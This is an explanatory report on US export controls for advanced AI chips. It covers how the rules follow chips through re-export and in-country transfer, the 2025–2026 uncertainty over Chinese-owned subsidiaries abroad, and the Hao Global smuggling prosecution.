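# How Controlled AI Chips Reach Chinese Buyers Through Re-export and Transfer, and the US End-Use Rules Meant to Stop It

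## How US chip export rules follow a chip after its first sale

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods to certain countries, buyers or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, by writing and enforcing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022 these rules have covered the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, above all those of Nvidia, which dominates the market. Anyone sending the most capable of these chips to China needs a license from BIS.

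Most of the chips go first to buyers in other countries, though. A server full of them may pass through several owners in several countries before anyone uses it, and each new owner can resell it, move it or use it for something other than what the first buyer promised. Diversion occurs when a controlled item reaches a user, place or use that BIS has not authorized. The EAR address this by attaching legal duties to the item, so they bind whoever holds it next.

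The chip controls began with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule dated October 7, 2022. It created new control categories for high-performance chips and computers that contain them, restricted some chipmaking equipment, and added controls on items for supercomputers and chip factories in China. It also required licenses for more foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that may not receive specified items without a license. BIS restated its reasons in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024): high-performance chips could help China modernize its military, design weapons and run mass surveillance.

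### Which chips the rules cover

BIS sorts goods by classification number, and the most important one here is 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote this entry a year after the first rule, and it now uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing speed, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

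The density measure is meant to stop buyers from ordering many small chips, each under the speed limit, and wiring them together. The 2022 version instead used the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips as its second measure, and Nvidia lawfully sold Chinese buyers versions of its chips with slower links.

Entry 4A090 covers servers and other computers that contain 3A090 chips. A ".z" after certain other entry numbers marks a product that BIS classifies mainly for another feature but that also meets the thresholds for chip controls. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the example of servers under 5A992.z, an encryption entry. "Advanced computing chips" is the usual shorthand for the whole set.

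The formula for TPP is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist mostly of this arithmetic. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is the speed that a manufacturer prints on a datasheet. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

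Nvidia's H100, in the SXM version that goes into eight-chip servers, works out like this:

1. For 16-bit numbers, Nvidia lists a speed of 1,979 TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), with an asterisk.
2. The asterisk matters. In another edition of the datasheet, Nvidia (2024) explains that starred figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data, and that speeds are half as high without it. TPP counts the speed without the shortcut, so the input is 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5.
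3. Multiplying by the bit length gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.
4. The 8-bit figures give the same answer: 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, some 3.3 times the 4,800 limit. Overlooking the asterisk, which marks throughput figures that assume sparsity, would double that result. The slower PCIe version, at 1,513 TFLOPS with sparsity, has a TPP of 12,104, still far over the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP, a threshold in BIS's newest rule, is the computing power of about 750 H100s. That is close to the 758 obtained by dividing 12 million by 15,832.

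### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three ways a controlled item can move. An export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A re-export (spelled "reexport" in the regulations) is a shipment "from one foreign country to another foreign country". An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

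Suppose a company in California sells a server with eight H100s to a company in Taiwan. The Taiwanese company sells it to a data center operator in Malaysia. The operator sells it to a second Malaysian company across town, which ships it to Shenzhen. Suppose also that none of the Taiwanese or Malaysian companies has a Chinese or American parent.

| Step | Term in the EAR | License needed for the destination before November 19, 2026? | And since then? |
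|---|---|---|---|
| California to Taiwan | Export | No | No |
| Taiwan to Malaysia | Re-export | No | Yes |
| One Malaysian company to another | In-country transfer | No | Yes |
| Malaysia to China | Re-export | Yes | Yes |

The last column reflects BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (the "Remote Access Rule"), which added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that the requirement applies to movements "to or within" the five countries, so the sale across town now needs a license too. The "No" entries in the earlier column leave out the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which on paper required licenses for these chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce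 that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Before November 2026, three of the four steps could happen without anyone asking BIS for permission, and the only illegal step was the one farthest from the United States.

That holds only if each sale was what it appeared to be. If the Californian seller is shipping the server to China through Taiwan and Malaysia, the EAR treat the first leg as an export to China. The same rule applies to re-exports, so a server sent from Taiwan to China by way of Malaysia is a re-export to China from the moment it leaves Taiwan. Such a shipment can follow the same route in the same crates as a series of real sales, so investigators usually have to use messages, invoices and payments to establish where the item was going when it set off.

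A change of end use counts as an in-country transfer even if the server never moves. BIS applied this to data centers in its May 2025 guidance. If a cloud company starts using chips it already owns to train AI models for a customer headquartered in China, that can be an in-country transfer that needs a license. Under the guidance, this is true only if someone knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

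A sale between two companies inside the United States is not an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. The seller breaks the rules only if it knows the chips are going abroad illegally.

### Why the rules bind a reseller abroad

A Malaysian company can need US permission to sell its own property to a Chinese company, because the United States claims jurisdiction over goods as well as people. The EAR apply to everything located in the United States, including goods passing through, and to "all U.S. origin items wherever located". BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) tells foreign companies that a US-origin item stays subject to the EAR "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold".

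Export rules that covered only US-origin goods would often miss AI chips. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and a server builder may also assemble the finished machine in Taiwan. That server can then go to Malaysia and on to China without entering the United States.

The foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR when the item meets conditions on both how it was made and where it is going. A chip meets the production condition if it is the "direct product" of listed US technology or software. It also meets the condition if the factory that made it, or a major piece of that factory's production equipment, is a direct product of such technology or software. This second test reaches very far because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools or on tools that embody American technology. The item must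 also belong to a controlled category, so the rule covers an H100 but not an ordinary phone processor.

BIS has widened the destination half of the test. The October 2022 version covered advanced chips headed for China. By 2024, according to an older BIS text of the rule, it covered chips headed for any country in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (apart from some close US partners), and chips headed anywhere for a company headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 add countries such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The text in force in April 2026 applied to "any location worldwide". So when the Taiwanese-made server leaves Taiwan for Malaysia, that first trip is already a re-export.

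A third path to jurisdiction covers foreign products with American parts. They normally come under the EAR when controlled US content exceeds 25 percent of their value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. For AI servers, the content test matters less than the direct product rule, which covers computers as well as bare chips and has no minimum share of value.

BIS can set conditions on the sale of any good subject to the EAR, but not every such sale requires a license. Most goods under the EAR move freely.

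### License requirements by destination, end use and end user

BIS can require a license because of where an item is going, how it will be used, or who will receive it. A sale has to pass all three tests, and the gaps in each one help explain the Chinese cases.

Destination controls apply by country. For advanced computing chips, the list grew from China in 2022 to Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in 2023, when BIS wanted to stop chips reaching China through third countries, and then to the five countries added in November 2026. These controls are the easiest to apply because exporters already have to name a country on the shipping papers. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that some chip controls apply on a "strict liability basis", which means that a seller who ships without a license breaks the rule whatever it believed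 about the buyer. Strict liability generally applies to the EAR's destination controls.

A country test is weak because it ignores what happens after a chip is delivered to a country where no license is necessary. Until late 2026, that test alone did not distinguish a Malaysian reseller with a customer waiting in Shenzhen from any other Malaysian company. Requiring licenses for more countries narrows the gap, but it adds paperwork for honest buyers there, and resellers can respond by moving to a country that is not covered.

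End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for. BIS's *Control Policy End User and End Use Based* introduces Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the older prohibitions on helping foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programs. BIS has since added controls covering supercomputers in China, military intelligence and, through the Remote Access Rule, data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. These controls can apply in any country, so they cover some cases that a destination test misses.

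Nothing about a chip shows what it will be used for. The same H100 can rank products for an online shop and simulate a warhead. An exporter mostly has to rely on the customer's word about the intended use, and the customer can change that use later without changing the hardware. End-use controls therefore generally apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and much of the law of diversion depends on what "knowledge" means.

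End-user controls depend on who the recipient is. The Entity List restricts recipients by name, so it cannot catch a company registered last month. The headquarters test requires a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the recipient itself is located. This test works well against a Chinese company that buys openly through its Singapore subsidiary, but badly against a middleman who has no Chinese parent and is truthful about his identity but intends to resell.

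In the example, any of several rules would have stopped the server if the last buyer had been described honestly. The rules are far less effective at stopping the first sale, which is to a buyer whose papers are in order.

### What a seller has to know

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes not only certainty but also awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or deliberately avoided learning the facts. A salesman who strongly suspects that a shipment is going to China and deliberately avoids finding out has knowledge in this sense.

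The "Know Your Customer" guidance that BIS attaches to the EAR explains what the standard requires of a company day to day. Absent warning signs, an exporter has no general duty to "go behind" what the customer tells it. If a red flag turns up, meaning a circumstance that suggests diversion, the seller must inquire, weigh the answers, and proceed only if they resolve its doubts. Otherwise, it can refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a license application. A seller that goes ahead with a red flag unexplained risks a finding that it had knowledge all along.

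Many of the listed red flags are old and apply to any kind of goods:

- The customer offers cash for something expensive that buyers usually finance.
- The customer turns down routine installation or training.
- The papers name a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, as the final destination.

The May 2025 guidance added red flags that fit AI chips, including a customer that never received advanced chips before October 2022, a delivery address that is a law office or virtual office, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the electricity, cooling and floor space for the servers it ordered. BIS also recommended that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated, ask who owns it, and look harder at data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Most of this is advice, so a seller that skips a recommended check has not broken the law by that alone, though the omission will look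 bad if the chips later turn up in China.

The guidance also forbids what BIS calls "self-blinding". A company may not cut off information that would normally reach it, for instance by telling its sales staff to stop customers from discussing where the product is going. Such a policy does not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company, so the compliance department's ignorance is no defense if the regional sales manager knew about a plan to divert the chips.

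The duty to inquire is better suited to catching complicit or careless sellers than to protecting honest ones from a skilled liar, because it depends on the information that reaches the seller. A careful smuggler makes that information look ordinary. A complete set of papers from a plausible company with a plausible data center raises no red flag, so the seller may rely on what it has been told.

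BIS can remove the doubt by telling a company that it needs a license. The EAR call these the "is informed" provisions, and BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) describes them in the sections on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses. They have become important for chips. In August 2022, six weeks before the October rule, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the A100 and H100 to China, as the company disclosed in a securities filing. A company that receives such a notice can hardly claim ignorance afterward. The notice takes effect without a public rule, so the company's competitors may not know about it. The Remote Access Rule contains a similar power over sales to data centers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

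### The sales chain, and who answers for a resale

The path from designer to user is longer than the server example suggests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three ways customers buy Nvidia's chips. Some buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which put the chips into working machines. The rest buy through distributors, only a few of which are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors rarely deal with the final user. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world.

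The US government gets less information about resales abroad than about the original export. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter must electronically file shipment details, which BIS and the customs service can consult. The filing names an ultimate consignee, the intended final recipient abroad, but that party may be a reseller rather than the user. When the reseller sells to someone in a neighboring country, nobody files anything with the US government unless the sale requires a license.

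BIS treats an order as a red flag if the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and it cites advanced computing items as a case where the seller would normally know. But a legitimate reseller buying for stock may not have a customer yet. For such cases, BIS's May 2025 guidance suggests that the seller ask whether the buyer will use, hold or resell the chips, get the next customer's name and address if there is one, and have the buyer promise to pass the EAR's requirements down the chain. This is only a partial remedy because it relies on each company to keep its promise.

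If the chips still reach China, liability falls first on whoever made the illegal shipment. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a distributor or reseller does later unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. The foreign reseller is liable in its own right.

General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to deal with an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. BIS has told banks that this applies to financing and other services, regardless of a person's nationality or location. A bank that lends against servers it knows were smuggled, or a technician who knowingly repairs them, can therefore commit a violation without shipping anything.

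That liability is harder to enforce against people and companies abroad. BIS can itself impose civil penalties on a foreign company and cut it off from American goods. It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US interests even where no violation has occurred, so it does not have to prove one. Criminal punishment requires proof that the defendant acted willfully, and the Justice Department must indict the person and then obtain custody, often through extradition. Evidence is also hard to get because the invoices and warehouse records are in another country. BIS may carry out post-shipment verifications abroad to check that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork, but its own regulations direct it to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. In practice, an inspector who wants to see a server in a Malaysian data center needs cooperation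 from Malaysia and from whoever controls access to the server.

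## Chinese-owned companies outside China: the headquarters test and the gap of 2025–2026

A Chinese internet company with a subsidiary in Malaysia may be able to get Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them. The subsidiary can order servers under its own name and address and run them in a data center outside China, while engineers in Beijing use them over the internet. Whether the seller needs a license for this has depended mostly on when the servers shipped.

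### Why the 2022 rule left subsidiaries alone

The October 2022 controls applied to advanced chips by destination. *US Drops New Export Controls*, an alert published at the time by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a license requirement for shipments "to or within China" and embargoed countries. Malaysia was not covered, so a server could go to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a license as long as it was meant to stay there. This was legal even if the seller knew who the parent was, unless another rule applied, such as the Entity List or the ban on helping weapons programs.

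At the time, the foreign direct product rule had the same limit, so a server built in Taiwan from Taiwanese-made chips and sold to Malaysia might not have been subject to the EAR.

Within a year, BIS had concluded that Chinese companies were using this opening. Its October 2023 rule cited "credible open source reporting" that they were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using and operating data centers outside China that contained such chips. The passage does not name any companies or give quantities.

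### The headquarters test of October 2023

BIS responded by adding countries to the destination control and by writing the headquarters test, § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, for everywhere else. The test took effect on November 17, 2023, and depends on where the buyer and its "ultimate parent company" have their headquarters. The regulation gives the example of a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China that operates elsewhere.

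A Chinese parent company therefore affects a buyer differently depending on the country. Vietnam is in Group D:1, so a seller needs a license to ship an H100 server to anyone there. Under the 2023 rule, BIS would presume approval for most buyers and presume denial for a subsidiary of a Chinese company. In Malaysia, which was outside the listed groups, a seller needed no license for most buyers but did need one for a Chinese subsidiary, and BIS would again presume denial.

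BIS's headquarters test covers companies that a test based on place of incorporation would miss. Many large Chinese internet companies have a parent incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run their businesses from Beijing, Hangzhou or Shenzhen. A holding company in Hong Kong does not exempt them either, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

Section 744.23 limits the control to cases where the seller has "knowledge", as the EAR broadly defines it, of the forbidden destination, use or user. Such knowledge is easy to show when a subsidiary carries its parent's name, but much harder when it does not. BIS also left room for a license exception covering some weaker chips, as well as powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

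For a little over a year, then, the subsidiary route was closed to anyone who used it openly.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, a law firm's alert on the legal-news site Mondaq, describes the rule's three tiers. Exports to 19 low-risk destinations would have stayed largely unrestricted. Exports to 25 embargoed destinations, including China, would have been close to impossible. For every other country, BIS would have approved exports up to a limit. The rule also created the first export control on the "weights" of advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training.

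According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a company could have exported more than 24 million TPP, or more than 1,500 H100s, without a license as a low-volume order.

The problem with the headquarters test began when BIS removed a provision that had become redundant. A new worldwide requirement, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), meant that every foreign buyer of ".a" chips, such as the H100, needed a license. BIS therefore no longer needed a separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries, and it took the ".a" chips out of § 744.23(a)(3). The text of § 744.23 as it stood in February 2025, which BIS publishes as *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, shows the change. Its paragraph on advanced computing still contains the headquarters test, but lists only the weaker ".b" items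 and 3A090.c, the entry for high-bandwidth memory.

This was harmless as long as the worldwide requirement was about to come into force. Sellers had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

### What sellers were left with after May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration argued that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reported that a formal notice would follow in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. BIS published one eighteen months later.

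Until then the rule's text stayed in the EAR. A seller in the summer of 2025 with an order for H100 servers from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have had to work out whether it needed a license. The headquarters test was in § 744.23, but the H100 was not on that section's list. Section 742.6 required a license to send an H100 anywhere, but BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement.

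Some lawyers thought BIS had dropped only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, so the headquarters test plainly still applied. Another alert from May 2025, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, said BIS had announced no change to its older chip controls, such as the license requirement for shipments to companies anywhere with a headquarters or parent in China.

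The opposite view rested on which rule contained the license requirement. For ".a" chips, the old text was gone, and the only provision that still required a license for this sale came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had told its officers not to enforce. A seller could reasonably ask which provision BIS would cite in a penalty case.

On the second view, the Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a license for the weaker ".b" chips but not for the H100, because the ".b" chips had never been removed from § 744.23(a)(3). It is hard to believe that BIS intended this, but agencies sometimes write rules with unintended results, and a seller is entitled to ask what the rule is.

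Until November 2026, the codified text required a license to send an H100 to Malaysia for any buyer, Chinese-owned or not, so there was no gap on paper. The dispute was over how much of that requirement BIS had promised not to enforce.

The promise had a procedural defect. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whether the May 2025 press release counted as a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office found that the planned rescission was not yet final, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule covered by the act, and BIS had not submitted it. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, thought the decision changed nothing for companies already operating under the older rules, but it did make the instruction less safe for sellers to rely on.

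### The guidance of May 31, 2026

In its roughly one-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS wrote that it had recently received questions about whether it still enforced the 2023 requirement for ".a" chips bought by Chinese-owned companies abroad, and that "the answer is yes". BIS published the guidance on a Sunday, and Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, call it "a rare weekend release".

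The headquarters requirement began in November 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule existed, so it was not one of that rule's "new compliance requirements", which BIS had declined to enforce. The non-enforcement policy therefore covered sales of ".a" chips only if the buyer had neither a headquarters nor an ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau.

The word "new" matters here. Lawyers writing in May 2025 reported a broader instruction not to enforce the rule pending its rescission. BIS's later description fits the purpose of the controls and avoids the odd result about weaker chips, and I don't think a reader of the whole history would find it far-fetched.

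It is weaker as a matter of fair warning. For more than a year, BIS left sellers to work out for themselves that one part of an unenforced paragraph was still in force. When companies complained that the October 2022 controls took effect too quickly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile supercomputer parts, yet it let the doubt about subsidiaries last twice that long.

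The law firms disagreed about what had survived. Baker McKenzie described a return to the 2023 end-user control. Hogan Lovells noted that BIS had placed the requirement in § 742.6, a strict-liability provision. If that is right, BIS revived the requirement in a stricter form than in 2023, while describing it as one that had never stopped applying. A seller deceived about a buyer's parent company would have had a defense under § 744.23 that § 742.6 does not offer.

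BIS was more lenient with data centers. It said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" that otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. Without this allowance, an operator that learned its servers had arrived without a required license could have violated General Prohibition Ten by keeping them running. Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The allowance also does not mention new purchases or cover the companies that sold the servers. BIS referred those companies to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, in which a company reports its own violations in the hope of a lighter penalty.

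The guidance named only a few classification entries, leaving it unclear whether it covered servers, which are what most buyers want. On June 17, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing ".a" chips.

### One buyer on four dates

Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary of an internet company headquartered in Beijing orders H100 servers four times. It gives its real name and owner each time, and the servers stay in Malaysia. Neither company is on the Entity List, and nobody plans to use the servers for military purposes. Each order ships soon after the subsidiary places it, which matters because the license requirement applies at the time of shipment.

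| Order | What the EAR required | What sellers believed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | No license | The text gave them no reason to think they needed one |
| June 2024 | A license under § 744.23(a)(3), with a presumption of denial | They needed a license |
| November 2025 | On paper, a license under § 742.6, as for every foreign buyer; BIS later said that it was still enforcing this for Chinese-owned buyers | Opinion was divided |
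| June 2026 | A license under § 742.6, which BIS had now publicly said it was enforcing for Chinese-owned buyers | They needed a license |

The entries about what sellers believed are based on the rules and on what lawyers wrote, since sellers rarely publish their legal opinions. The evidence for late 2025 is better because Crowell & Moring described uncertainty "in the trade community" and BIS acknowledged receiving questions. Neither identifies a company that went ahead with a sale.

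The November 2025 seller has the greatest legal exposure. On BIS's reading, it made an unlicensed sale and could face a civil penalty. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove willfulness in a criminal case, because the seller could point to the May 2025 press release. If the subsidiary counts as a bona fide operator, it could keep using the servers, but it would need a license to buy another rack of them in June.

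### How many chips did subsidiaries buy in the gap?

Critics of BIS, including former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, say that Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of chips through overseas subsidiaries while the headquarters test was in doubt. BIS says that the license requirement never lapsed. These claims could both be true, in which case the chips were sold without the required licenses.

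The public documents support the number only indirectly. BIS would have had little reason to write an allowance for data centers unless it thought some of them held chips covered by the guidance. Its references to self-disclosure also suggest that it thought so. This is decent evidence that sales took place, but it doesn't show whether subsidiaries bought five thousand chips or five hundred thousand. Neither the guidance nor the alerts about it from Baker McKenzie, Hogan Lovells and Crowell & Moring give a count.

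A few large sites could power 200,000 H100s, so electricity needs don't rule out the claim. Nvidia rates the server version of the chip at up to 700 watts, so that many would draw up to 140 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. That is fourteen times the size at which BIS tells sellers to look harder at a data center. A fleet that size would be difficult to hide, and records of power connections and building permits might be a good place to look for it.

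A proper count of chips "bought in the gap" would include only ".a" chips that sellers shipped to Chinese-owned companies between May 2025 and May 2026, in countries where the headquarters test was the only obstacle. It would exclude weaker chips, which § 744.23 covered throughout, and a subsidiary's purchases in Vietnam, where the older destination control applied to everyone. Chips that a Malaysian company owned and rented to Chinese customers raise a separate legal question, and including them could greatly inflate the total.

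Nvidia and the server builders may have the sales records to settle this, if they recorded who owned their customers. BIS may learn something from self-disclosures, but federal law restricts what it can publish about individual companies' license applications and similar filings. Large purchases by subsidiaries are quite believable, but "hundreds of thousands" is an informed critic's estimate that no public count yet supports.

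### Where the test sits since November 2026

The Remote Access Rule ended the argument about location. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, removing the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and several license exceptions, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

BIS also wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That is slightly inconsistent with the May guidance, in which BIS said it was enforcing a requirement for ".a" chips through a paragraph that the rule had rewritten. BIS can answer, as it argued in May, that the requirement was older than the paragraph.

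The headquarters test for all advanced computing hardware is now back in § 744.23(a)(3), where BIS first put it in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That section is built around the seller's knowledge. The move makes little difference for the Malaysian subsidiary, because Malaysia is one of the five countries to which BIS has added a destination requirement. The test matters more in a country such as Japan, where a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license but an ordinary buyer does not.

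BIS used the new rule to explain how broadly it reads the test. The regulation covers chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS reads "for" to include chips that the Chinese company buys, directly or indirectly, even if somebody else receives the servers. BIS also applies the test when a Chinese customer remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power, which is part of the dispute over rented chips. It says that the test "has never been" narrower than this, and that companies in violation should disclose it. This was the second time in six months that BIS had told companies an old rule had always meant something many of them had not understood it to mean. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past data center deployments "contestable".

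### Who can still slip past it

The test depends on two terms that § 744.23 does not define, one of which is "headquartered". A company may have its registered office and chief executive in Singapore and most of its engineers in Shenzhen, and the section does not specify which of these determines where it is headquartered. It also does not address companies founded in China that move their head office abroad. If the move is genuine and the company has no Chinese parent, the wording seems not to cover it.

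The other term, "ultimate parent company", is easy to apply to a wholly owned subsidiary, whose chain of owners can be followed to the top, but harder to apply to a joint venture. Baker McKenzie reports that lawyers have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. BIS did not settle this in its May guidance, which refers to "an ultimate parent company" in one place and to entities with "ultimate parent companies" in another. The answer could decide whether a seller needs a license to sell to a data center owned equally by a Chinese and a Malaysian company.

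Minority stakes probably fall outside the test in most cases. If a Chinese company owns 30 percent of a Japanese operator and a Japanese company owns the rest, the ultimate parent would ordinarily be Japanese. The 2025 text of § 744.23 mentions majority ownership only in the instructions for reviewing license applications, which hints at BIS's thinking but doesn't set a threshold for needing a license. A 30 percent shareholder can still have a great deal of influence, especially if it is also the main customer. Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies raise separate questions under the Entity List.

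BIS has gone further in its new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies, expecting them to check whether anyone in China or another Group D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Holland & Knight reads this as extending the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the new control as covering companies owned by individuals in China, which would matter for a business that belongs to a Chinese investor and has no parent company. It is unclear whether BIS would apply either reading to an ordinary sale of servers under § 744.23.

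With nominee owners, who hold shares on paper for someone else, it is harder to prove who a purchase is for than to interpret the rule. If a Japanese citizen nominally owns a company that buys servers with a Chinese company's money and on its instructions, BIS's reading is that the purchase is "for" the Chinese company. The seller may see only a Japanese shareholder, a Japanese address and a payment that clears. Crowell & Moring advises sellers to identify the ultimate beneficial owners, the people who really own or profit from a company, but corporate registries often show only the nominee. A seller who ships without seeing a red flag has not violated § 744.23, but the people who arranged the purchase may have, and investigators would first have to identify them.

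## Hao Global: chips bought inside the United States and shipped to China

In October 2024, a Texas company called Hao Global began buying Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo and sending them to China. Hao Global had no Chinese parent company for a seller to discover. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, is a naturalized US citizen, and Lenovo handed over the chips in North Carolina. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on October 10, 2025. The Department of Justice announced the pleas two months later in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, along with charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors call the investigation Operation Gatekeeper.

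Hsu has admitted his part. The accusations against Gong and Yuan come from sworn complaints that BIS agents made to have them arrested, and both men have pleaded not guilty.

### The orders

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, and it sat inactive for ten years, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Its office was a vacant suite. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) lists these as 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s, which averages just under $22,900 a chip.

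*Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (The Wire China, 2026) gives the fullest published account of the plea agreement. In October 2024 Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, drove them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

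In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 more baseboards, priced at $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta on February 24.

Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York. According to *Criminal Complaint*, by BIS special agent Christopher O'Neill (2025), Gong hired workers there to cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", which agents believe is a made-up brand. Export papers described the goods as adapters.

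More than $50 million of Hao Global's funding came from China. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the money reached Hsu through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

### How much arrived, and how much agents seized

The orders in the case totaled $160 million, but most of the chips never left Lenovo's possession. KEDT (2025), a Texas public radio station, describes the full amount as smuggled, while the Department of Justice wrote more carefully that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" that much.

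| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $160.8 million | Chips that Hao Global bought or tried to buy |
| $53 million | What Hao Global paid |
| About $50 million | Prosecutors' estimate of the chips that reached China |
| $30.3 million | Goods that agents detained in New Jersey, some of them from another seller |
| More than $50 million | All the Nvidia products and cash seized in the operation |

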